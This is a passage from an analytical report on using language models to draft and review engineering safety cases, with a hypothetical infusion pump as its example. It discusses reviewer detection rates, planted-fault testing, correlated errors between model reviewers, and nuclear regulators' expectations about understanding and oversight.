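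Barrett and colleagues support this with reports from practitioners. In one, an outside review found that a missile defence system was at risk of launching by accident. A participant partly credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is one person's explanation of one success, so it is weak evidence about how often outside reviews work.

They also expect the two sides' biases to cancel out, or at least to substantially correct each other. That can happen when both sides have the same facts and weigh them differently, but not when the challengers receive only the safety case, because neither bias will reveal the nurses' complaints. The challengers need access to the company's files and permission to talk to its staff.

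A few remaining doubts can greatly reduce confidence in the overall claim. Barrett and colleagues calculated that in a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, each needed about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the overall claim (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The pump fragment depends on G2, G3, G4 and the completeness of the hazard log. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, confidence in G1 is only about 81%.

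### Deciding before reading

Before opening the draft, a reviewer can list the pump's hazards and the evidence a sound case should contain for each. The reviewer can then ask the author about anything on the list that is missing from the case.

Unlike citation checks, this method can reveal a missing hazard. It probably takes an afternoon or a day, much less time than reading hundreds of supporting documents. It fails when the reviewer doesn't know enough about the system to think of the hazard.

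No published trial seems to have tested which review methods help safety assessors find the gaps in a fluent text. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people recorded a judgement before seeing a machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts did this, and the AI's advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in only about 7% of assessments.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar result for experts who rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's. The researchers had planted errors in some of the AI's ratings. Experts' average agreement was 2.73 with the planted errors and 3.85 with the correct ratings. They revised their own rating in 21% of the 312 instances with a planted error, and only 17% of those revisions, about 11 ratings, went in the wrong direction. But they detected only 29% of two-point errors, compared with 55% of four-point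 errors.

Reviewers who record their own judgement first may be reluctant to change it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, people identified an object themselves before receiving advice, and both the West Point group and the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. If safety reviewers reject a correct reassurance, they only waste time, but rejecting a correct warning could lead them to approve a dangerous pump. A reviewer who has recorded a favourable judgement should therefore need very little persuasion to investigate a new doubt.

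Designers of AI tools have tried something similar with *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that make people think about a task before they can continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that first proposed a plan. The forcing function about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. This is encouraging for safety cases, where much of the argument can depend on an assumption such as A1, that the hazard log is complete.

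The simpler measures described earlier had mixed results. Accuracy warnings helped physicians, and teaching students about automation bias helped in part, but neither a second person at the screen nor the word "Verify" on every instruction made a difference. This gives reason not to rely on a reminder or an extra signature. Forcing functions are stronger, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that they often make a tool less usable and less pleasant to use. An assessor who has to answer the same question about each of 400 documents will also probably start giving the same answer every time.

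### Planting known errors

A company can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting faults in a copy of the safety case. Someone who will not take part in the review adds the faults and keeps a sealed list of them. The estimate is the share of planted faults that the reviewers find.

Suppose the company plants 10 faults in the case, and the reviewers find 6 of them plus 9 real ones. If the reviewers are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found about 60% of the real faults, so the case had about 15 real faults and about 6 are still to be found.

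Ten planted faults are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Finding 6 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so between one and 25 real faults could remain. Planting 40 and finding 24 would narrow the range to about 43% to 75%, but reviewers would spend time on 40 invented faults.

The planted faults also need to resemble the real ones. If the company only changes numbers, a high score won't show whether the reviewers can spot a missing hazard. It should plant invented reports, outdated tests, lost qualifiers and omissions, and score each type separately. It also has to remove every planted fault before anyone uses the case, so it makes sense to work on a copy.

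The exercise is most useful for comparing review methods. A company could give half its assessors the draft immediately and ask the other half to list hazards before reading it, then count the planted omissions each group finds.

### Marking what a model wrote

Companies could also mark the passages that a language model drafted. This would help a reviewer decide which citations to look up first.

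An AI label could make some readers less careful. In the annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, all the wrong suggestions carried an AI label, and people with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer of them. The experiment did not show whether people would have corrected more of them without the label.

Marks on model-drafted lines also stop helping reviewers once a model drafts nearly everything, because almost every line has one. It would then be more useful to mark the lines that an engineer has compared with the source, with the engineer's name and the date. The next reviewer might trust these marks too much, so some of the random checks should include lines marked this way.

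### Models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of language models as reviewers. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four assurance cases written by people. The models reviewed each case on four criteria: whether the argument was understandable, whether its form was correct, whether it was complete and unambiguous, and whether anything could defeat it. Three prompt styles, with five runs of each, brought the total to 960 reviews.

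One of the researchers then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example of a review. GPT-4o did worst, averaging 3.59 when the prompt included neither. The models made the generic suggestions mostly when they had no detailed instructions.

One of the cases, for a painkiller pump, contained the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" with nothing beneath it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. But all four models missed some undeveloped goals, even though a missing branch is visible on the page. They also reported false problems, for example by referring to parts of the argument that did not exist.

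The models were more useful for checking an argument's form than for finding defeaters, the reasons it might fail. With the best prompt, DeepSeek-R1's usefulness score was 1.9 for form and 3 for defeaters, where lower is better. Agreement among the models' ratings of which cases were good was also low, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Yu and colleagues counted a model's complaints about supporting documents it had not received as mistakes. In a safety review, though, such a complaint can be the right response. If a model has only the text of the pump case, its review should include a note that LT-114 was not provided.

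The study had no list of known faults to compare the reviews with, so it can't show what share the models found. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured this by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

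AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three of the systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Two open models tuned to review machine learning papers found less than 3% of all the planted errors in either field. A company that buys a "safety case reviewer" should test it on planted faults before relying on it when it reports none.

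These newer systems are probably a better guide to current abilities than Yu's four models. But a scientific paper contains much of the information needed to check it, such as its methods and results, while most of the evidence for a safety case is in other documents. Litvak also did not count false alarms, which take up a reviewer's time.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much access to the sources matters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial summaries drafted by another AI, and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts, which were too recent to be in its training data. The researchers varied this limit and tested 25 defective drafts at each setting.

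| Lookups allowed | Defective drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Without lookups, the model caught none of the bad drafts. With lookups, its first one checked the incorrect line about twice as often as a random lookup would have. A model reviewing the pump case would similarly need the test reports and the register of documents. With only the safety case, it could check whether the argument is consistent, but not whether the evidence is true.

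### Models that raise doubts

A model can instead suggest doubts for engineers to investigate. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used a model to generate 171 such doubts, called defeaters, for two industrial safety cases. The cases covered a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. The cases' developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or real errors.

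Viger (2025) gave more detail in a later talk with the same title. Three reviewers assessed the defeaters and found that about 52% gave concrete information on what was wrong, where and why. About 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or made no sense. Eight practitioners also used the tool while working on safety cases, and added about 32% of its suggestions. In that study, about 23% of the defeaters were found only by people and about 30% only by the model. The practitioners thought the tool was especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

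These are good results for a brainstorming tool, but engineers also have to review the suggestions that aren't worthwhile. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each of the 171 defeaters, the review takes 28.5 hours. About 43 are worthwhile, so finding each one takes about 40 minutes. That time is well spent if one of them prevents a death, but not if an ordinary checklist would have produced the same 43.

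It is also hard to judge which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared two experts' scores for the same set. On whether the cruise control defeaters explained why the problem mattered, the experts agreed on 42 out of 75, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57%. Agreement was better on the other questions but never more than moderate. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to score defeaters, using the ones on which the experts agreed. This makes the scores more consistent but helps less with the defeaters that experts dispute.

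Viger argues that a model's mistakes do less harm when it proposes defeaters than when it drafts the argument, because an invented defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence. An engineer who investigates it will be too cautious rather than unsafe. This is true of a single defeater, but a long list can cause the harms that Alberdi and colleagues described for mammogram software, such as leading the engineer to drop a concern that is not on the list.

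Bloomfield had similar worries after asking ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to the claims in an engineering project's report. The models produced interesting details and a useful second opinion, and the exchange helped him understand the case. They also found the general class of problem that contained what he judged to be the key defeater, but they missed the defeater itself.

He warns that a long list of doubts can obscure the important ones, and that generating more of them is "somewhat addictive" and can replace actual thinking. An engineer who spends a day sorting 171 suggestions may feel they have examined the pump thoroughly, even though they never considered how a patient would use the button.

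### How much does a second check add?

Suppose a person and a model each miss 30% of the flaws in a safety case. As with the engineer and the assessor earlier, both miss a flaw 9% of the time if their misses are independent. If the misses are correlated, the formula has a second term:

P(both miss) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here p and q are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the person and the model both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5% of the flaws. The person alone misses 30%, so adding the model removes about a third of the missed flaws, compared with 70% if the misses were independent.

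The person may also check less carefully because a model is checking too. The table shows what happens if this raises the person's miss rate from 30% to 50%.

| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Person misses 30%, model misses 30% | 9% | 19.5% |
| Person misses 50%, model misses 30% | 15% | 26.5% |

In the worst of these cases, the pair misses 26.5% of the flaws, only slightly fewer than a careful person working alone. The calculation also assumes that the person accepts every correct warning. If they dismiss a fifth of the flaws that only the model catches, the 19.5% miss rate rises to 21.6%.

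The person and the model tend to miss the same gaps, partly because they read the same text and lack the same files. If the complaints are not in the folder, neither will find them. When one model reviews another's draft, shared training data adds to the problem. Models learn about infusion pumps from many of the same public documents, so if few of these mention battery changes, the drafting model is likely to leave them out and the reviewing model is likely to miss the omission. Running the same model several times is an even weaker check. Barrett and colleagues used a panel of model instances to estimate how likely various defeaters were, and the estimates varied little over ten runs. This shows that the method is repeatable, but copies of one model can all make the same error.

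Correlation also distorts estimates of how many doubts remain. Bloomfield borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They tag and release one catch, then count the tagged fish in a second catch. If one model lists 20 doubts, another lists 24, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 24 / 8 = 60. The models have found 36 between them, so an estimated 24 remain.

If shared training data raises the overlap to 16, the estimated total falls to 30. The models have found 28 of these, so only two doubts appear to remain. The search looks nearly complete because the models found many of the same doubts. Bloomfield estimated about 70 doubts from a combined list of 40, but he called this speculation and did not consider the number meaningful.

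Still, Litvak's systems were only partly correlated, and pooling them raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. A second model is worth using if it differs from the first and can open the sources, and if the human reviewer checks the case as carefully as they would without it.

### An order of work for the pump case

The reviewer should do the independent thinking first and bring in a model late:

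1. **List the hazards and the expected evidence before opening the draft.** Work from the pump's features, its users and incident reports. The patient's button should be on the list, and someone who knows the hardware may add battery changes.
2. **Read the claims with the list alongside, and record a provisional judgement.** The generic breakdown into hardware, software and staff errors has no place for the patient's button. G4.1 only restates G4, so cross it out.
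3. **Open the sources for the claims that matter most, and apply the four citation checks.** LT-114 is not in the register, so check every other citation too. DL-072 covers version 3.8, MF-020 records nine failures, and the pump stops within four seconds, not "immediately".
4. **Search outside the case.** Read the complaints file and the failed tests, and ask nurses and technicians what has worried them. The three early doses turn up here.
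5. **Write one page arguing that over-infusion is not adequately controlled.** For this pump, the page is easy to write. If it were still hard after a proper search, that would be some evidence for G1.
6. **Give the sources to a different model from the one that drafted the case.** Ask for no more than ten doubts, each with the claim it affects and a test that would settle it. Keep the reviewer's own list back, so that the model has to find the problems for itself.
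7. **Record each doubt as sustained, refuted or open.** Three early doses are enough to sustain the doubt about the lockout unless the manufacturer can explain them. Until it has fixed the fault and tested the lockout on version 4.2 with battery changes, G4 is unsupported, and so is G1.

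## If a model drafts the case, does anyone still understand the risks?

Suppose the pump's manufacturer fixes the lockout timer, tests it on version 4.2 with battery changes, and has a language model draft a new safety case in which every citation is correct. The engineer in charge checks each citation and signs. Two years later the company changes its battery supplier, and the new battery takes slightly longer to fit, so the pump is without power for longer. The engineer has to decide whether this puts any claim in the safety case in doubt. Someone who had worked out the argument would probably think of the lockout timer at once, but someone who had only compared citations with sources might not.

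Some safety engineers think this kind of knowledge is the main reason to write a safety case. If they are right, a company that leaves the writing to a model could get a correct document and still lose most of the benefit.

### A duty to understand the hazards

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, has eight fundamental principles that its inspectors use to assess safety cases. The fourth, FP.4, explicitly requires dutyholders, the organisations responsible for nuclear sites, to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" through "a comprehensive and systematic process of safety assessment". *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) quotes this wording from the 2014 edition of the principles.

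According to ONR's guide for inspectors, *Safety cases* (TAG-001, 2026), the owner of a safety case has to understand it, including its assumptions and the limits it sets on operation. If other people did the work, the owner needs enough technical ability to understand and act on it. The people who will use the case should also help prepare it.

ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) revises FP.4. It keeps the words about understanding and control, but asks for "a suitable and sufficient safety assessment" instead of a comprehensive and systematic process. ONR presents the revision largely as a simplification, so it may not intend to change the meaning. Still, people have to go through a process themselves, whereas a company could obtain an assessment from a consultant or a model. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

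FP.4 also requires dutyholders to *demonstrate* their understanding, and a safety case can do this only if a good one is hard to write without understanding the system. Suppose that 80% of teams that understand their system can produce a convincing case, and 20% of teams that don't. By the measure in the previous section, a convincing case then has a weight of (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6 as evidence of understanding. If language models raised these figures to 95% and 85%, the weight would fall to about 0.06. (All four percentages are invented.) The regulator would then need another way to find out what the company understands.

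### Useful struggle and wasted effort

In the 2025 slides whose title begins "People struggle to produce good assurance cases", Bloomfield cites FP.4 and distinguishes three kinds of struggle:

- **Type 1:** people struggle and *therefore* produce a good case.
- **Type 2:** people struggle and produce a good case *despite* it.
- **Type 3:** people struggle and don't produce a good case.

Bloomfield associates Type 1 with understanding and Type 2 with efficacy. Working out why the lockout might fail is a Type 1 struggle, for example, while renumbering references is a Type 2 struggle. He wants to separate producing the document from the essential understanding, and to evaluate how automation affects each. He argues that a company that sees the safety case report merely as an artefact will automate it differently from one that thinks understanding is the key.

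People can't always tell which kind of struggle they are having. Bloomfield notes that editorial issues can lead to "Eureka moments". He also suggests that a claim that is hard to translate into logic may be complex and need attention. In his translation trial, for example, an engineer would need to find out how well somebody had done the assessment to supply the missing verb in "Threat assessment by system architecture". A model can supply a verb immediately, without anyone having to find that out.

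Bloomfield describes a research tool, Synthesis Assistant, that is meant to leave the useful part of the work to people. It builds the structure of an argument from the top claim, a description of the system, the evidence, possible defeaters and a set of *theories*, which are general rules for how claims of one kind support claims of another. Reviewers then concentrate on whether each theory is valid and suits the system, and Bloomfield calls the rest "knitting". He expects larger cases to benefit more, but he also lists doubts about the idea, including that theories are hard to understand.

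Engineers can also design a system so that they have less to understand. Bloomfield's example is a guard, a device that keeps a system within safe limits even if its other components behave unexpectedly. If the pump had a simple, separate circuit that stopped the motor above a maximum rate, its engineers would need to understand that circuit very well, but could rely less on their knowledge of the main software.

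### The argument against drafting by model

In their report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that companies offering to generate licensing documents misunderstand what licensing is for. (Guerra also co-wrote *The future of goal-based assurance cases* with Bishop and Bloomfield.) Licensing runs from the choice of a site to the plant's decommissioning, and its aims are to reason about the plant's safety, explore trade-offs between designs and communicate why the result is safe. The documents record this reasoning, and producing them serves the principle that those responsible for the risks should understand and control them.

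In an example from a Microsoft proposal, a user gives an OpenAI model a diagram of an intake well from a nuclear plant's renewal application and asks what it shows. The user then asks the model to adapt a table of permits for a project in Pennsylvania. Guerra and Khlaaf object that nobody who needed help with such basic material would be allowed to work on a licence. This is a fair criticism of the example, but vendors often simplify their demonstrations, so the example is weak evidence of how an experienced engineer would use the model.

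Their evidence on accuracy and time is now less convincing. They cite tests in which GPT-4o and a version of Claude answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, but those models are old, and a drafting tool would have the company's documents to work from. They also expect that reviewing a model's draft properly would take longer than writing without one, and cite an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. But those tools were from early 2025. The Idaho test is more relevant because its nuclear analysts were judging a safety document, and they estimated that the draft would save about half the usual time.

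The argument about understanding doesn't depend on any of these figures. It would apply even if the model never made a mistake, because the engineer with the new battery would still have to know why the old argument worked.

Graydon and Lehman argue that when a company introduces a model, people stay in its safety process but their job changes from writing to supervising. Supervision is a different task, and nobody knows how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman see thinking as the hard part of an assurance argument and say a company "can't automate it away". They ask how much money a company can save by automating "some typing", and they worry that automation will make the thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short.

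Their question implies a limit on the savings. If an engineer spends 70% of the time on a safety case thinking, a tool that did everything else instantly would save 30%. To save more, the engineer would have to think faster with the tool's help or do less thinking. The Idaho estimate of one half doesn't show which of these happened, or whether that chapter needed less thought because other engineers had already designed and analysed the facility.

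### The argument for drafting by model

The US Department of Energy intends to have AI write first drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. Its spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian, the tool in its reactor demonstration, can identify missing or inconsistent information that human reviewers might miss over several rounds. This is plausible, because a person who reads one report in March and another in June can easily miss that they give different temperatures, while a model can compare them in minutes. The engineer who then works out which temperature is right will learn something about the reactor.

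The demonstration was an easy case for the department's argument, however, because experts had already done much of the thinking when they wrote the safety analyses that the tool used. Converting their work into another regulator's format is largely a Type 2 struggle, though not entirely, since the tool had trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges. In the longer term, the department plans to use the same design of tool to generate preliminary safety analyses. The objection would apply much more strongly there, because the tool would be writing the kind of document that experts had written before the demonstration.

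A model could also help people understand an existing safety case. The World Nuclear News viewpoint *Revolutionising nuclear safety documentation* describes software that would read a new assessment of how radiation weakens steel, extract the key values and identify the systems affected. An engineer could also ask it how using a crane twice as often would affect the crane's safety claims. The pump engineer could use such a tool to ask which claims depend on the battery. This may be the best reply to Guerra and Khlaaf, because an engineer who regularly asks questions about a safety case could know it better than one who wrote it years ago and never looked at it again. But the tool's answer would include the lockout timer only if somebody had already discovered that the timer depends on the battery.

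Some in the industry want larger changes. AI4Nuclear, a special interest group of Britain's Nuclear Institute, has outlined a *UK Nuclear Sector AI Strategy* that includes guidance on using generative AI for "safety case support". It also proposes a new operating model with proportionally fewer people working on safety case development and safety management. This differs from using AI to give experts more time for review. If a model halves the time an engineer needs and the company then employs half as many engineers, nobody has extra time for review. The group does want more training in AI, and channels for staff to report problems when a model's output conflicts with their judgement.

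### What regulators had said by late 2026

In TAG-001, issued in June 2026, ONR expects a safety case to be transparent about where and how its authors used AI, including for drafting text, compiling arguments and safety analysis. The dutyholder should apply "appropriate oversight" to make sure the material suits its purpose and safety is assured. The draft principles of July 2026 contain a similar expectation about oversight, but call for disclosure to the reader only where AI substantially influences the content or analysis. A company that used a model only to correct spelling would probably not have to disclose it under that wording.

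Neither passage forbids using a model to draft a safety case or defines appropriate oversight. Both documents are guidance for inspectors and mostly don't create legal duties. The legal duty to produce an adequate safety case comes from the site licence, and ONR states that a licensee cannot delegate its prime responsibility for safety. The licensee would therefore still be responsible for a hazard that its model left out.

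ONR uses AI too. According to its consultation document (2026), it had AI help with the wording of the revised principles, under human oversight. It has also supported trials of language models for its own regulatory work (*Regulatory sandboxing*, 2026). If regulators came to rely on models to read safety cases, a company's model could write a passage and the regulator's model could summarise it without anyone reading it closely.

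The sandbox report is mainly about two uses of AI to analyse images or video in nuclear installations. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator and companies work through a new technology together before anyone deploys it. This one found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation, though ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position. The findings don't carry over to safety cases written by a model, because checking an argument is very different from checking whether software has labelled an image correctly.

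ONR also paid for research by Adelard, a safety consultancy, but this research is not ONR policy either. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) lists writing safety cases among the possible uses of generative AI in the nuclear industry. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) recommends that the industry agree on principles for using AI in the safety lifecycle, including to generate evidence for safety cases. It also mentions the risk that the sector will gradually lose safety skills. That loss would affect more than any single safety case. Today's reviewers learned to judge arguments partly by writing them, and an engineer who has only edited a model's drafts may be worse at spotting what is missing.

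In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an AI strategy in 2023 and a joint white paper with the British and Canadian regulators in 2024 on developing AI systems for nuclear applications. In April 2026, the team behind the Energy Department's demonstration was seeking a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. The department supports using models for drafting, but that is not the NRC's position. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, NRC rules require a licensee to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. A company would have to meet that standard whether a person or a model wrote its application.

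### Human authors who don't understand the system

Companies were producing safety cases that they didn't understand long before they had language models. In an appendix to TAG-001, ONR reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of common faults from the Nimrod review. Owners routinely outsourced their safety cases to consultants who might never have visited the aircraft or other equipment. Some cases written only for compliance were a "secretarial exercise", and secretaries at consultancies prepared a few of them. People could access the full Nimrod safety case from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The appendix also includes Tim Kelly's list of traps. He thought the worst was to treat producing a document as the aim.

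Long documents make this worse. Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they protect will read one, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change*. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR explained that it wants companies to return to practical documents that they use to run their sites. A model could help by shortening a long case, provided that it kept the qualifiers, but it also makes it possible to add another 200 pages with almost no effort.

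It is therefore unfair to compare a model's draft only with the work of an engineer who thought through every hazard. The alternative may be a template that somebody filled in without much thought, or a consultant's report that the owner never read. An engineer who questions a model's draft closely might understand the pump better than one who fills in a template.

But consultants usually understand at least some of what they wrote, and the owner can phone them and ask why they left something out. An engineer can ask a model the same question, but its answer may be a plausible explanation produced afterwards instead of the actual reason. Adelard raises a similar doubt about whether a model's written reasoning shows why it produced its output. Consultants are also expensive, which gives a company some reason to do the work itself, and a model removes most of that reason.

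### How to tell whether understanding was lost

One way to find out is to take the safety case away and question the person who signed it. For the pump, an assessor might ask:

- Which assumption worries you most, and what would happen if it were false?
- What does the lockout timer do while someone changes the battery, and how do you know?
- If we bought motors from another supplier, which tests would you repeat?
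- What evidence did you look for and fail to find?

Some of the questions should have answers that are not in the document, because an engineer with a good memory could recite the answers that are. The last question is especially useful because a finished draft normally doesn't mention the searches that failed.

Researchers could test this by giving three groups of engineers the same files and the same number of hours. The first group would write the safety case themselves, and the second would edit a model's draft. The third would work out the hazards and the argument before a model wrote them up. An examiner who didn't know which group each engineer was in would then question them all, without letting them consult the document, and do so again six months later. If the editors did as well as the writers, the objection would be much weaker. If only the third group did as well as the writers,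 companies could still use models to draft, but only after their engineers had done the analysis. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on safety cases.

An inspector doesn't need to wait for the results before interviewing the owner of a particular case. TAG-001 already expects owners to understand their safety cases, however they produced them.

### Which tasks carry little of the thinking?

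Until there is better evidence, a company has to judge which parts of the work it can give to a model without losing much understanding. The table gives a rough ranking based on judgement, not measurement.

| Task | How much understanding the work builds | Example from the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and numbering | Almost none | Renumbering the goals after someone adds a branch |
| Rewriting a finished analysis for other readers | A little | A two-page version for nurses |
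| Comparing documents | A little from the search, more from resolving a conflict | Two reports give different lockout times |
| Finding evidence for a claim | More than it seems, because a failed search reveals a gap | Looking for the lockout report and finding that there isn't one |
| Listing hazards and stating assumptions | A lot | Realising that a battery change might reset the timer |
| Judging whether the evidence is enough | A lot | Deciding whether 100 battery changes are sufficient |

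The fourth task, searching hundreds of files for a report, is the hardest to assign. It is tedious, and a model that returns "no lockout test found" could do it well and help the engineer learn of the gap sooner. But if the model fills the gap with an invented or loosely related report, the engineer may never learn of it. A company could let the model search and require the engineer to write one sentence by hand for each important claim, explaining why the evidence is enough.
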